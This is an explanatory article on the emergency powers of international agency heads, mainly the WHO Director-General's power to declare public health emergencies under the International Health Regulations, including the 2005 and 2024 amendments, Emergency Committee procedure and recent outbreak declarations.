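# Emergency powers of international agency heads and their procedural limits

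## What emergency powers agency heads have, and where they came from

An international agency is an organization that states create by treaty to do a job none of them can do alone, such as tracking epidemics or checking that nuclear material stays out of weapons. Its member states fund it and direct it through a governing body, an assembly, board or council where their delegates vote. Between meetings, the agency's permanent staff, called the secretariat, does the work. The agency head leads the secretariat and answers to the governing body.

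Most experience with emergency powers comes from two agencies. The World Health Organization (WHO), founded in 1948 and based in Geneva, has a World Health Assembly of all its members and a smaller Executive Board. The Assembly appoints the Director-General on the Board's nomination. Medical specialists made up almost half of the WHO's professional staff in the mid-2010s, and very few staff were lawyers or economists (Heath 2016, *Global Emergency Power in the Age of Ebola*). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, has a General Conference of all its members and a Board of Governors of 35 states. The Board appoints the Director General with the Conference's approval. The Board meets several times a year and takes up the nuclear affairs of particular countries, so the Director General seldom waits long for a meeting of governments that can act on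 a report. The World Health Assembly normally meets once a year, in May, and a virus can spread worldwide between sessions.

That gap in time is the usual reason for letting an agency head act alone. In the second half of the twentieth century, full assemblies of states looked blocked and ineffectual, and work moved to secretariats and expert bodies. Heath calls this the "flight from the plenary", a phrase borrowed from the legal scholar Jochen von Bernstorff. Another reason is self-interest, because a government with an outbreak on its soil stands to lose trade and visitors by announcing it, and a vote among governments gives it time to argue against an announcement.

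Many political scientists treat states as a principal and an international agency as their agent, as *International authority and the emergency problematique* (Kreuder-Sonnen, 2019) explains. The states cannot foresee every case when they write the agency's terms, and they often know less than the agency about what is going on. The agency therefore has discretion to do things the states never wanted, and the states try to limit this discretion through oversight and the threat of sanctions, such as cutting funds. An emergency power deliberately widens the agency's discretion when oversight is hardest.

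### Four kinds of power

People use "emergency power" for four different things that an agency head might do, and the four ask very different things of a state.

The WHO Director-General can officially declare an outbreak a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), meaning an extraordinary event that threatens other states through the spread of disease. The Director-General must consult the state where the event began but can declare a PHEIC even if that state objects. Other agencies can also declare emergencies. Africa CDC, the African Union's public health agency, declared a continental mpox emergency in 2024 before the WHO declared a PHEIC, according to Global Strategy Lab's *Who Has the Power to Declare a Global Health Emergency?*

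When declaring a PHEIC, the Director-General issues temporary recommendations on matters such as quarantine, vaccination or screening at borders. The treaty defines these as non-binding advice, so governments are free to refuse them. Heath thinks their largest effect is directly on travellers and consumers, who read the advice and change their plans. The WHO also issues many recommendations outside this formal procedure. Jansen (2021), in *Administrative Law Rules and Principles in Decisionmaking of the World Health Organization*, counted more than 100 WHO documents on COVID-19 by December 2020. Over half were technical guidance, some of it addressed directly to companies and the general public.

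When an agency head demands information or access, the state has already promised by treaty to give it. The IAEA Director General can seek a special inspection, beyond the routine ones, when the information a state provides is not enough for the Agency to do its job. The WHO Director-General has a weaker power. If a state does not report an outbreak, the Director-General may declare an emergency based on reports from other sources.

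The power to give binding orders is rare, and the heads of the WHO and the IAEA do not have it over states. The clearest example of a body that has it is the UN Security Council, which is made up of governments. Less than three weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it adopted Resolution 1373, which obliged every state to criminalize support for terrorists and freeze their funds. Officials have come close to this power when they controlled money. According to Kreuder-Sonnen, in 2015 the European Commission, the European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund (the Troika) made the release of Greece's third aid package conditional on their right to review and potentially veto Greek economic legislation.

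Advice and orders are less distinct in practice than the legal wording suggests. The WHO had no binding power during the 2003 outbreak of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), yet the *Washington Post* wrote afterwards that the agency "gave orders that no one wanted to be the first to disobey".

### SARS and the 2005 Regulations

SARS, a new form of pneumonia, appeared in November 2002, reached 32 areas, infected 8,096 people and killed 774. Under the International Health Regulations of 1969, then in force, the WHO secretariat could publish only what the affected government approved. A contributor to the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog writes that the WHO then had basically no authority beyond gathering and passing on information.

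Gro Harlem Brundtland, the Director-General, went well beyond that. In April 2003 the WHO advised travellers to postpone non-essential trips to Hong Kong and the Chinese province of Guangdong. Over the following weeks it extended the advice to ten areas in all, including Toronto. It did not involve the affected governments in the decision and had no express mandate from the Assembly. It also publicly rebuked China for its handling of the outbreak. China objected fiercely and withheld information, which Kreuder-Sonnen points out it was entitled to do under the 1969 rules.

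Chains of infection ended within months, and most governments counted Brundtland's response a success. In May 2005 the Assembly adopted new International Health Regulations, which came into force in June 2007 and gave the Director-General standing authority to declare an emergency and issue recommendations. Under a procedure that had not existed in 2003, the Director-General must first hear an Emergency Committee of experts, whom the Director-General picks, and the WHO publishes the committee's views. The Director-General makes the final decision. Recommendations lapse after three months unless the Director-General renews them.

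SARS only partly explains this power. The WHO secretariat had already spent years seeking a revision of the old rules, but the negotiations had gone nowhere. Heath cites the lawyers David Fidler and Lawrence Gostin, who described the SARS response as a rollout of the revisions already planned. The crisis let the WHO show states how the rules they had declined to adopt would work in practice, and Kreuder-Sonnen reports that all of them then agreed, some grudgingly. The response set a strong precedent because people credited its success to a bold official, regardless of how much the travel advice did to stop the disease.

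States also took back some authority in 2005. Brundtland had addressed the public, but the new Regulations direct recommendations to governments. Heath reads this as a modest attempt to roll back part of what the WHO had claimed for itself. He doubts that it changes much, since a published recommendation that states refuse entry to an area tells a traveller the same thing as advice to stay away. The flow of COVID-19 guidance that Jansen describes also suggests that the change had little effect.

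### Why emergency powers stay, and when states cut them back

Kreuder-Sonnen, a political scientist, treats SARS as one case of a wider pattern. He argues that in a crisis, an international organization expands its authority in one large, open step and justifies it by necessity. He calls this an "authority leap", in contrast to the mission creep that scholars had mostly written about, in which a bureaucracy stretches its task slowly and hopes that nobody notices. For a case to count, the organization must have widened its own discretion at the expense of other institutions and of those it governs, and it must have defended the step, openly or by implication, as required by the emergency.

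His article examines the Security Council's law-making after September 2001, the WHO's actions in 2003, and the euro crisis, in which the Troika set the terms of rescue loans. In each case, the exceptional power outlived the emergency. The Council passed further resolutions of the same type in 2004, 2014 and 2017. The WHO's member states adopted new Regulations in 2005. European governments amended a treaty to give the rescue fund a legal basis.

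He gives several reasons for this ratchet. The most powerful states must at least tolerate such steps, and they usually gain from them, so the governments best placed to reverse the change have the least reason to try. In 2004, a sizeable group of states, including Brazil, India and Pakistan, argued against letting the Security Council legislate again, but they lost to permanent members with vetoes. Formal reversal often needs unanimity or a large majority. International courts are weak, and a breach of international law that enough states applaud can become the new rule. *Securitization and emergency governance in global health*, an earlier paper he wrote with Hanrieder, warns that using emergency power once makes it easier to treat the next problem as a security threat.

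All three cases in the article show the ratchet, so they cannot be used to identify when it fails, as Kreuder-Sonnen acknowledges. His book, *Emergency powers of international organizations*, examines that question through six case studies, some of which ended in containment. His summary of the book for the website E-International Relations, *International Organizations' Emergency Powers*, contrasts SARS with the 2009 swine flu pandemic, after which a backlash led to several restrictions on the WHO's authority. He explains the different outcomes by how arguments about proportionality were settled. In his account, a power survives if its defenders can persuade others that the threat was serious, the measures worked and the harm to other people's rights was tolerable, and it shrinks if critics win that argument.

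The best support for this comes from a comparison inside the Security Council. After September 2001 the Council began to legislate for all states, through Resolution 1373, and to blacklist named terror suspects, who faced severe sanctions and could not appeal. The United States and most of the other permanent members wanted to keep both practices. The legislation stayed, but the blacklist became much less arbitrary after years of protest and a 2008 judgment in which the EU's highest court struck down European measures that implemented it. Since the powerful states wanted the same thing in both cases, their power cannot explain why the outcomes differed. Kreuder-Sonnen attributes the difference to the arguments available to each side, because denying individuals any hearing was far harder to defend than imposing duties on governments. Access to courts may also explain part of the difference,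 since people on the blacklist could sue in European courts, while governments that disliked the resolution had no comparable option.

Criticism can also restrain an agency without any change in its rules. Some diplomats suggested that the WHO hesitated over Ebola in 2014 because critics had accused it of overhyping swine flu, and Heath thinks the accusations likely made officials more cautious.

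### Heath on experts who have to make political decisions

Benton Heath, a US State Department lawyer writing in a personal capacity, is concerned more with why using the power so often causes controversy than with whether the power lasts. Agencies like the WHO ask for deference because they know more about their subject than governments do. But epidemiology cannot settle whether a situation justifies extraordinary measures, or whether a travel warning is worth the harm it causes. When experts make these choices, critics can attack them as bad science or as political decisions by people nobody elected.

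Heath finds this weakness in decisions about whether an emergency exists, who advises on it, and what to do about it. His evidence is the WHO's two most criticized responses up to that time. In the spring of 2014, when the charity Médecins Sans Frontières was already warning of an unprecedented Ebola outbreak, WHO headquarters let its African regional office and national governments lead the response. It changed course after 20 July, when an air passenger carried the virus from Liberia to Lagos. Officials treated the flight as the event that made the outbreak international, although the disease had already crossed borders on land and the Regulations require only a risk of international spread. In 2009 the WHO had done the opposite, following a written plan with six alert phases designed for a deadly virus. When swine flu turned out to be relatively mild, the organization removed references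 to severity from its published material and kept escalating. It also kept the names of its Emergency Committee members secret, which fed suspicion about ties to drug companies.

Both cases are failures at one agency, so they show how expert authority can break down but are weak evidence of how often it does. Heath also does not claim to give a causal explanation. He studies how officials justified their actions, and he lists other likely causes of the Ebola delay, including earlier budget cuts to the WHO's emergency units.

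Legal scholars such as Adrian Vermeule argue that nobody can write specific rules for emergencies in advance, and that officials can interpret vague standards like "proportionate" to allow whatever they want. Heath accepts much of this criticism of standards, but argues that procedural rules are different because anyone can check whether they were followed. Such rules name who decides, whom that person must consult and what must be made public. He proposes three principles for the WHO: "managed decentralization" for the decision to declare an emergency, "epistemic openness" for the choice of advisers and "forced dissent" for policymaking.

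Such procedures do not limit every form of influence. Heath notes that taking emergency decisions away from the Assembly may push governments into back channels, where those with close ties to the Director-General or money to give have more influence. Private donors can use the same channels, and by 2012–2013 the Gates Foundation was the largest single contributor to the WHO's budget.

In 2003 Brundtland and her staff made almost all the decisions about the emergency themselves. A formal power separates those decisions, and the WHO and the IAEA have assigned them differently. The questions are who defines an emergency, who advises the agency head, and who chooses the advisers. They also include who makes the decision, whether it may go against the advice, how long it lasts, and who can stop it.

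## Defining an emergency and its levels

At the WHO, states defined an emergency in a treaty, but the definition leaves much room for judgement, and the Director-General decides whether an event fits it. Article 1 of the International Health Regulations (IHR) defines a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) as an extraordinary event that the Director-General determines, through the treaty's procedure, to be a risk to other states through the international spread of disease and to "potentially require a ...".

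- An event can be an outbreak or anything else that could cause disease. The Regulations count any illness that could do significant harm, whatever its origin, so a radiation leak or a contaminated medicine can qualify as well as a virus.
- The event has to be extraordinary, a word the Regulations leave undefined.
- It has to put other states at risk, but the disease need not have crossed a border yet.
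- It has to be one that might need a coordinated response. The Director-General does not have to show that it does.
- The Director-General has to make the determination. However bad an outbreak gets, it is not legally a PHEIC until then.

The 2005 definition sets no threshold for deaths, fatality rate or number of countries affected. By the time of SARS, the older Regulations covered only plague, cholera and yellow fever, so a government with a new kind of pneumonia had no duty to report it. The 2005 definition covers new threats, but it gives officials and critics much more to argue about.

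### The four questions of Annex 2

Governments use a more concrete test to decide whether they must report an event to the WHO, a flowchart in Annex 2 of the Regulations called the decision instrument. A health ministry must report even a single case of smallpox, SARS, polio or a new subtype of human influenza. It must apply four questions to cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, Ebola and several other diseases, and to any other event of potential international concern, including one with an unknown cause. If the answer to at least two questions is yes, it must notify the WHO within 24 hours of its assessment.

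In an invented example, doctors in a port city admit 14 people with severe pneumonia in ten days. Three of them die. Two of the patients are nurses who had treated the others. Laboratory tests rule out every known cause. A daily ferry connects the city to a neighbouring country, where nobody has fallen ill. The table applies the four questions listed in *Global Public Health Security* to what the ministry knows.

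| Question | What the ministry knows | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the public health impact of the event serious? | Three of 14 patients have died, and hospital staff are falling ill | Yes |
| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | No test identifies the cause | Yes |
| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | The ferry runs daily, but nobody knows how easily the disease passes between people | Unclear |
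| Is there a significant risk of international trade or travel restriction? | No other government has reacted yet | Unclear |

Two clear yes answers are enough, so the ministry must notify the WHO without waiting to settle the other two questions. The ministry would also have to go through the questions for a cholera outbreak in a country where cholera returns every rainy season, but it might answer yes only to the one about impact. It would then have no duty to notify, although the Regulations still encourage it to keep the WHO informed.

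The weak point is that the ministry assesses its own outbreak. To answer the question about trade and travel, it must predict the reaction it fears, and a ministry that would rather stay quiet can find reasons to answer no. *The New Amendments to the International Health Regulations* (Berman and Sharma, 2024) gives fear of this reaction as the likely reason China hesitated to report COVID-19, and points to the economic damage South Africa suffered after it detected the Omicron variant.

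In 2024 the states made this slightly harder. The amended Annex 2 lists clusters of severe acute respiratory disease with an unknown or novel cause among the events that a ministry must assess using the questions. This wording would clearly cover the port city. Phelan and Gostin (2025), in *The International Health Regulations (Fourth Edition)*, think the change does not alter states' obligations, because such a cluster would probably have triggered an assessment anyway. The amendment also leaves the ministry to answer the questions.

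Notification does not make the event a PHEIC. The Director-General considers Annex 2 alongside the state's own information, the Emergency Committee's advice, the scientific evidence and an assessment of the risks. The definition does not settle whether the event in the port city qualifies. One reasonable official could hold that an unknown disease that infects nurses is already extraordinary and may need an international response, while another could hold that one city with 14 patients and a working hospital does not need one yet.

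### How Emergency Committees have used the definition

The committees that advise the Director-General have not settled it either. In *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees*, Mullen, Potter and colleagues reviewed 66 committee statements on nine outbreaks of influenza A, Middle East respiratory syndrome, polio, Ebola, Zika, yellow fever and COVID-19. For each statement, they recorded which of the three Article 1 criteria the committee cited for or against declaring a PHEIC, and the language it used to explain itself. The criteria are an extraordinary event, a risk to other states through international spread, and a possible need for a coordinated response.

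Committees often did not say which criteria they thought the outbreak had met, or why. Their interpretations of the criteria were often vague, and they applied them inconsistently. Even after reading all 66 statements, a government would struggle to predict the advice on the next outbreak.

The study covers only what committees published, and a committee could weigh all three criteria carefully in a closed meeting and then publish a poor summary. The 66 statements are also not independent decisions, because the same committee typically meets several times about one outbreak. The study does show that outsiders cannot check the advice against the treaty, which matters because the legitimacy of this power rests on expertise. It does not show that any particular declaration was wrong.

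Mullen and colleagues want standard guidance on what each criterion means and want committees to name the criteria behind their advice. The 2024 amendments include neither change. They require the Director-General to send all States Parties the evidence behind temporary recommendations and the committee's membership and views, but not a finding on each criterion.

### The pandemic emergency

The amendments did add a level above the PHEIC, called a pandemic emergency. The event must already be a PHEIC, and a communicable disease must be the cause, which rules out chemical and radiation accidents. Four further conditions must all hold:

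1. The disease has spread widely to and within several states, or is at high risk of doing so.
2. It is exceeding the capacity of health systems in those states, or is at high risk of doing so.
3. It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, including to international travel and trade, or is at high risk of doing so.
4. It requires rapid, equitable and enhanced coordinated international action that involves the whole of government and the whole of society.

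The words "high risk" let the Director-General act before hospitals are overwhelmed. They also make the conditions easier to meet than they first appear, since three of the four can rest on a forecast. The condition on international action describes how the world should respond, so it adds little to the facts the Director-General must establish.

Under the new paragraph 4 bis of Article 12, after determining that an event is a PHEIC, the Director-General must determine whether it is also a pandemic emergency, having considered the same matters. Berman and Sharma point out that this second step requires no extra procedure or source of information.

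If the pneumonia from the port city reached three countries, with a handful of patients in each, the Director-General could declare a PHEIC without also declaring a pandemic emergency. To declare a pandemic emergency at that stage, the Director-General would have to judge that wide spread, overwhelmed hospitals and serious disruption were all highly likely. Few people would dispute the declaration once wards were full in a dozen countries and airlines had cancelled routes.

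The higher level has no legal effect of its own under the Regulations. Phelan and Gostin found that the amended text mostly adds the words "pandemic emergency" wherever it mentions a PHEIC, without attaching separate powers or outcomes. The WHO must coordinate the response and help states get access to medicines and vaccines in every PHEIC, whether or not it is a pandemic emergency.

Any additional effect would have to come from a different treaty. The Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025, uses the same definitions, so a determination by the Director-General would trigger duties under it. The agreement binds only states that ratify it, and in September 2025 governments were still negotiating an annex on sharing pathogen samples and the benefits from them.

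The main argument for the new level is that the word "pandemic" prompts governments to act. The Director-General declared COVID-19 a PHEIC on 30 January 2020, and many governments did little. On 11 March he described it as a pandemic. News organizations reported this as a formal declaration, although the Regulations gave him no authority to declare a pandemic. Phelan and Gostin count the WHO's delay in using the word among the reasons governments were slow to respond, and say that negotiators came to see a power to declare a pandemic as vital for mobilizing attention and money. The evidence for the word's effect is mixed, because the virus had spread much further by March and governments may have been reacting to that. But if the word influenced them at all without legal standing, a formal declaration could plausibly do the same.

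### Adoption and rejection

The amendments began in January 2022, when the United States submitted a broad package of changes to the Regulations. That May, the Assembly could agree only on shorter deadlines for future amendments, and it opened a wider negotiation, which drew more than 300 proposals. On 1 June 2024, the last day of that year's session, it adopted a much smaller set by consensus.

Unusually, an amendment to the Regulations binds every State Party that does not reject it in time. The Director-General notified states of the amendments on 19 September 2024. States had ten months to reject them, and the amendments entered into force on 19 September 2025.

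Eleven States Parties rejected the 2024 amendments: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. Seven did so because their constitutions or laws require parliamentary or other domestic approval first, and they intend to withdraw their rejections once they have it. Canada expressed full support for the WHO's role in its letter, and the German government wrote that it "greatly regrets" the step. Most of the eleven had less time because the 2022 change cut the period for rejection from 18 months to ten. The Netherlands had rejected that change and kept the longer period, but still expected to miss its deadline of 19 March 2026.

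Israel's letter rejecting the amendments cites "the continuation of the current circumstances". Italy's health minister gave no reason, and neither did the American note of 17 July 2025. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. publicly objected that the terms were vague and that the amendments would widen the WHO's role at the expense of national sovereignty. President Trump had already ordered the country to leave the WHO, but a state that leaves can remain bound by the Regulations. The United States therefore needed a separate rejection to keep the amendments from applying to it.

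Iran, New Zealand and Slovakia had rejected the shorter deadlines adopted in 2022, so the amendments were due to take effect for them only on 19 September 2026. France, Hungary, Ireland and South Africa, among others, accepted the amendments but said they needed until then to adjust their laws.

A Director-General who declares a pandemic emergency will therefore address governments bound by different versions of the treaty. For a state that rejected the amendments, the higher level does not exist, but the event would still be a PHEIC and the duties that come with a PHEIC would still apply. Because the new level adds no duties under the Regulations, the difference has little practical effect for now. It would matter more if the Pandemic Agreement came into force with obligations tied to a pandemic emergency.

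### The dispute over the Director-General's powers

In *The 2024 Amendments to the International Health Regulations*, two lawyers, Amrei Müller of University College Dublin and Silvia Behrendt, who runs the Global Health Responsibility Agency, criticize the amendments on three grounds, mainly that the thresholds are too vague. They argue that the PHEIC definition was already loose and that the states could have added a benchmark for severe or life-threatening disease but did not. They cite the mpox PHEIC of July 2022, which the Director-General declared after five deaths, and the COVID-19 PHEIC, which lasted more than three years although infections were, on average, rarely fatal. They expect more declarations of this kind.

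The charge of vagueness is right. Annex 2 gained no guidance on how to tell a pandemic emergency from an ordinary PHEIC, and the findings of Mullen and colleagues support the charge. The prediction of more frequent declarations is weaker. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) sets out the changes article by article and includes none to the PHEIC definition. Since every pandemic emergency must first be a PHEIC, the new level cannot turn a harmless event into an emergency.

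A severity benchmark would also cause problems. Early in an outbreak, nobody knows the fatality rate, because doctors see the sickest patients first and miss mild infections. And a disease with a low fatality rate can kill millions if it infects most of the world, as COVID-19 did. The condition on health-system capacity is the closest thing to a severity test in the Regulations, and it better reflects the total burden, which is what matters. But it applies only to the higher level.

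Müller and Behrendt also object that the amendments let the Director-General declare an additional kind of emergency and make recommendations that expressly cover "relevant health products", such as vaccines and medicines. They worry that drug companies will press for recommendations that favour their products, and find no safeguard against this in the text.

Munoz Tellez (2025) takes the opposite view in *New Amendments to the International Health Regulations*. She works at the South Centre, an intergovernmental policy organization of developing countries, but writes in her own name. She argues that the amendments give the WHO no enforcement power and leave the Director-General's recommendations non-binding. The text supports her, because the amendments did not change the definition of temporary recommendations. She also says that the rejecting states acted mainly to assert sovereignty,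 but that claim does not fit the letters of the seven that were waiting for domestic approval.

Her answer addresses the law better than the practical worry. A declaration that compels nobody can still lead to shifts in funding and border closures, as Heath observed of WHO travel advice. The amendments let the Director-General decide and recommend slightly more than before, though not order a lockdown, and people who distrust the WHO reasonably complain that it may use soft powers in ways that are hard to contest.

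The third objection is procedural. Article 55 of the Regulations requires the Director-General to send states the text of any proposed amendment at least four months before the Assembly that considers it. Müller and Behrendt say the Assembly broke this rule. The final wording certainly did not exist four months ahead. A draft from the working group's eighth meeting, in spring 2024, still contained a provision that the Assembly's text lacks.

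The defence has to be that Article 55 covers proposals, and states had been negotiating the original ones for well over a year. On a stricter reading, states could never amend a proposal in the last four months, which would make compromise very difficult. The defence is plausible, and no government opposed adoption on the day. But legislators and the public had no chance to study the final text before the Assembly adopted it, and the rule exists partly for their benefit. The ten months allowed for rejection made up for some of this.

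### One level or several

In spring 2024, negotiators dropped a proposed "early action alert" from the draft amendments to the International Health Regulations. This left unresolved a criticism made after COVID-19, that a yes-or-no alert like the public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) warns the world too late. The WHO can publish advice earlier, but the Regulations give it no formal alert below a PHEIC.

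Some scholars and experts proposed dividing the PHEIC into three levels, one of two suggested remedies, and Berman and Sharma summarize their proposal. Level 1 would be a high-risk outbreak in one country that might spread, level 2 would be limited spread in several countries, and level 3 would be large clusters in several countries with continuing local transmission. The port city would be at level 1 within days of its report.

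The early action alert was more modest. It would have let the Director-General, after deciding that an event was not a PHEIC, issue a formal alert with information and non-binding advice on how to prepare in case the event became one.

The case for an intermediate alert is strong in theory. A mistaken alarm does more harm at the highest level than at an intermediate one. If the highest level is the only formal alert, an agency head who has suffered for one mistaken alarm will wait before raising another, as the WHO seems to have done over Ebola in 2014. In 2022 the independent committee that oversees the WHO's emergencies programme recommended a graded public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC).

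The objections are partly political. An early alert brings forward the loss of trade and reputation that already makes governments slow to report. A ministry that expects an alert after 14 cases might decide not to report them. Phelan and Gostin add that critics thought an intermediate level would fragment global health further, and that the expert committee reviewing the proposed amendments, on which Gostin sat, repeated this concern in February 2023.

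More levels also mean more thresholds to argue about. The three-level proposal has the same flaw as the WHO's six-phase influenza plan of 2009, because it measures how far a disease has spread but not how much harm it does. The early action alert avoids arguments over new thresholds because it doesn't require any.

States eventually added a higher alert level but no lower one. This makes sense if governments failed in 2020 because they ignored the alarm, but it does little if the alarm came too late. Both happened to some degree. Governments largely ignored the January declaration, and reviewers found that the alert system was too slow for a fast-moving respiratory virus.

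For the early stage, only a small change to Article 10 remains. When a government refuses the WHO's help and the risk is large enough, the WHO "should" now share what it knows with other states, where the old text said that it "may". The change does not cover a government that cooperates fully while its outbreak stays just below the threshold, which is where the early action alert would have been most useful. Algeria seems to have missed the difference between the drafts. In July 2025, it wrote to the WHO to welcome the creation of a pre-PHEIC early warning mechanism that the Assembly had not adopted.

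## The steps from first report to declaration

Articles 6 to 12 of the International Health Regulations cover the steps from a health ministry's first assessment to the Director-General's decision. Articles 48 and 49 govern the committee that advises on that decision. The example below uses the invented port city again to show how the steps fit together.

### Notification within 24 hours

Article 6 of the International Health Regulations gives a country's health ministry 24 hours to notify the WHO. The 24 hours start once the ministry has assessed the event, so delaying the assessment also delays the deadline. Annex 1 partly addresses this by requiring every state to build the capacity for its national authorities to assess any report of an urgent event within 48 hours. In a country where that works, the WHO should hear of an outbreak within three days of the report reaching the national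 level. But Annex 1 requires only that the capacity exist and sets no deadline for a particular outbreak.

The ministry notifies the WHO through its National IHR Focal Point, an office the WHO must be able to reach at all times. It reports any health measures it has taken and keeps sending information such as laboratory results, case and death counts, and the help it needs. If the event falls within the IAEA's field, the WHO must notify that agency immediately.

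A ministry that knows too little to answer the Annex 2 questions has no 24-hour deadline. Article 8 used to say that the ministry "may" keep the WHO informed and consult it, but the 2024 amendments changed "may" to "should", as the European Commission's comparison of the texts shows. The ministry can also ask the WHO to help assess the evidence.

### Reports from other sources

If the ministry doesn't report the outbreak, the WHO may still hear of it from a newspaper, a doctor or another government, and Article 9 lets it use such reports. The article also requires other states to inform the WHO within 24 hours, as far as practicable, when they find evidence of a health risk abroad that could spread disease internationally. The neighbouring country would have to do so if a ferry passenger arrived with the disease.

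Before the WHO acts on an outside report, it must consult the state where the event is reportedly happening and try to get the report verified. It may keep its source confidential only where it can justify this. Under Article 10, the state has 24 hours to answer or acknowledge the request and to send the public health information it has. The deadline covers only "available" information, so a ministry that has not tested its patients can comply by sending very little. The WHO must also offer to help the state assess the risk.

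Article 11 limits what the WHO may pass on. Unless the ministry agrees otherwise, the WHO may not make a notification generally available to other governments until one of several conditions holds:

- The Director-General has declared a PHEIC.
- The WHO has confirmed international spread.
- Control measures are unlikely to stop the disease, or the state lacks the capacity to carry them out.
- The movement of travellers or goods calls for immediate international controls.

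The WHO must consult the state before releasing information on any of these grounds. After informing governments, it may also inform the public if other information about the event is already public and people need an authoritative account.

This confidentiality is presumably meant to make reporting less damaging for a ministry. As a result, the neighbouring country might not learn of the 14 patients straight away, although the daily ferry would give the WHO a good reason to tell it.

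### The preliminary view and the 48-hour rule

*Current practice in implementing the IHR provisions*, a 2023 set of slides by Carmen Dolea of the WHO's secretariat for the Regulations, describes how staff handle a verified report. They prepare a rapid risk assessment, in which they always consider whether to bring the event before an Emergency Committee. The Regulations do not mention this internal document, and their procedure starts when the Director-General considers that a PHEIC is occurring.

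The Director-General must then consult the affected state about this preliminary determination, and Article 12 provides for two outcomes:

- **The state agrees.** The Director-General asks the Emergency Committee for its views on temporary recommendations.
- **The two sides reach no consensus within 48 hours.** The Article 49 procedure applies. The committee meets, the state can put its case, and the Director-General decides whether the event is a PHEIC.

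The 48-hour rule gives the state a chance to be heard but no veto. After two days, an objection has the same effect as no answer. If an outbreak affects several states, an objection from one of them would presumably be enough to prevent a consensus, though this is not explicit in the Regulations.

The 48-hour limit applies only to the consultation. The committee still has to meet afterward, and no article sets a date for that meeting, so a Director-General could let weeks pass without breaking any deadline.

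Article 12 leaves some doubt about whether the Director-General can declare an emergency before the committee meets. When the state agrees, only the recommendations go to the committee. But the article also lists the committee's advice among the matters the Director-General must consider before any determination.

Practice has varied. In January 2020 (COVID-19) and June 2022 (mpox), the Director-General first asked the committee whether the event was a PHEIC. In May 2026 he followed the procedure for cases where the state agrees. TimesLIVE's *WHO declares Ebola outbreak in DRC, Uganda health emergency of international concern* (2026) reports that he declared a PHEIC over an outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda after consulting both governments, and that he said he would urgently convene a committee to advise on temporary recommendations.

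### The five matters the Director-General must consider

Article 12(4) lists what the Director-General must consider. The facts TimesLIVE reported about the Ebola declaration show what might come under each item.

1. **Information from the affected states.** By 16 May health authorities had reported 8 confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths in the Congolese province of Ituri. Uganda had two confirmed cases in its capital, Kampala.
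2. **The decision instrument in Annex 2.** Ebola is one of the diseases to which a ministry must always apply the four questions.
3. **The advice of the Emergency Committee.** There was none yet.
4. **Scientific principles, the available evidence and other relevant information.** Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, and no approved vaccine or specific treatment existed for the Bundibugyo virus, the type of Ebola involved.
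5. **An assessment of the risks** to human health, of international spread and of interference with international traffic. The virus had already crossed a border, and people in the affected areas travelled a great deal.

Article 12 does not rank the matters the Director-General must consider or set a minimum for any of them. The Director-General must consider the committee's advice in the same way as the state's case numbers, and may find either unconvincing. The list is also open-ended, since it includes "other relevant information". It is better understood as a guide to what a justification should cover than as a test an event must pass.

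In the Ebola case, the Director-General decided at the same time that the outbreak was not a pandemic emergency, the higher level.

### How an Emergency Committee meets

Under Article 49, the Director-General convenes the meeting and picks the experts from a standing roster and other WHO panels. Members can meet by telephone, by video or in writing, though Dolea reports that they had moved entirely to video calls since COVID-19. The Director-General sends them the agenda, information about the event and any temporary recommendations the WHO proposes. The members elect their own chair.

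The affected state has a right to present its views. The Director-General must tell it the date and agenda with as much notice as necessary, but the state may not ask for a postponement to prepare its case. Otherwise, a government could extend the 48-hour limit for as long as it chose. China presented its account when the committee on the new coronavirus first met, on 22 January 2020. The members disagreed on whether the event was a PHEIC, and the Director-General reconvened them the next day, after China introduced new containment measures in Wuhan. He also invited Japan, South Korea and Thailand, which had reported cases by then. On 23 January the committee advised against a declaration, and on 30 January it advised in favour of one. He accepted its advice both times.

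After the meeting, the committee sends the Director-General a brief summary report with its views and any advice on recommendations. The Director-General then makes the final determination under Article 49(5). The committee cannot declare an emergency or block one. In July 2022, the committee on mpox did not reach a consensus, and the Director-General declared a PHEIC anyway.

The Director-General also has considerable influence over the advice. The 2024 amendments placed Emergency Committees under WHO's general rules for expert committees, though Dolea's slides already gave those rules as the basis for convening the committees. Under the rules, published in WHO's *Basic Documents*, the Director-General is secretary of every expert committee and may make statements to it at any time. An earlier edition of the full rules, WHO's *Regulations for Expert Advisory Panels and Committees*, gives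 members some protection by requiring two-thirds of them to be present and barring changes to their report without the committee's consent.

As an exception, the same edition lets the Director-General point out to the chair any opinion in the report that might harm the interests of the WHO or a member state, and the chair may delete it without asking the other members. In an Emergency Committee, such an opinion could well be that a member state's outbreak threatens other countries.

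### Publication afterwards

Article 49(6) requires the Director-General to send states the determination, the committee's membership and views, and the evidence for any recommendations, and "subsequently" to make this information public. A Director-General who overrules the committee must therefore do so publicly, and this publicity is the main check the committee provides.

There is no deadline here either. After the second meeting of the 2026 Ebola committee, the WHO published temporary recommendations on 24 August and a report with the committee's views four days later, both under the title *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). The committee met for a third time on 17 November. According to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), the Director-General decided the next day that the PHEIC continued. The WHO announced its updated recommendations on 27 November.

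A delay of a few days matters little in an outbreak that has already gone on for months, but at the start governments need the reasoning and the advice together. The wording also requires the Director-General to publish the committee's views when declaring an emergency, ending one or issuing recommendations, but it is unclear whether this duty applies after a decision not to declare. The WHO published the committee's views after such decisions in January 2020 and June 2022.

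### Votes and dissent

The Regulations do not require an Emergency Committee to vote. They do provide for majority votes in the Review Committee, a separate body that advises on how the Regulations work and on amending them. Members of the Review Committee may attach dissenting reports.

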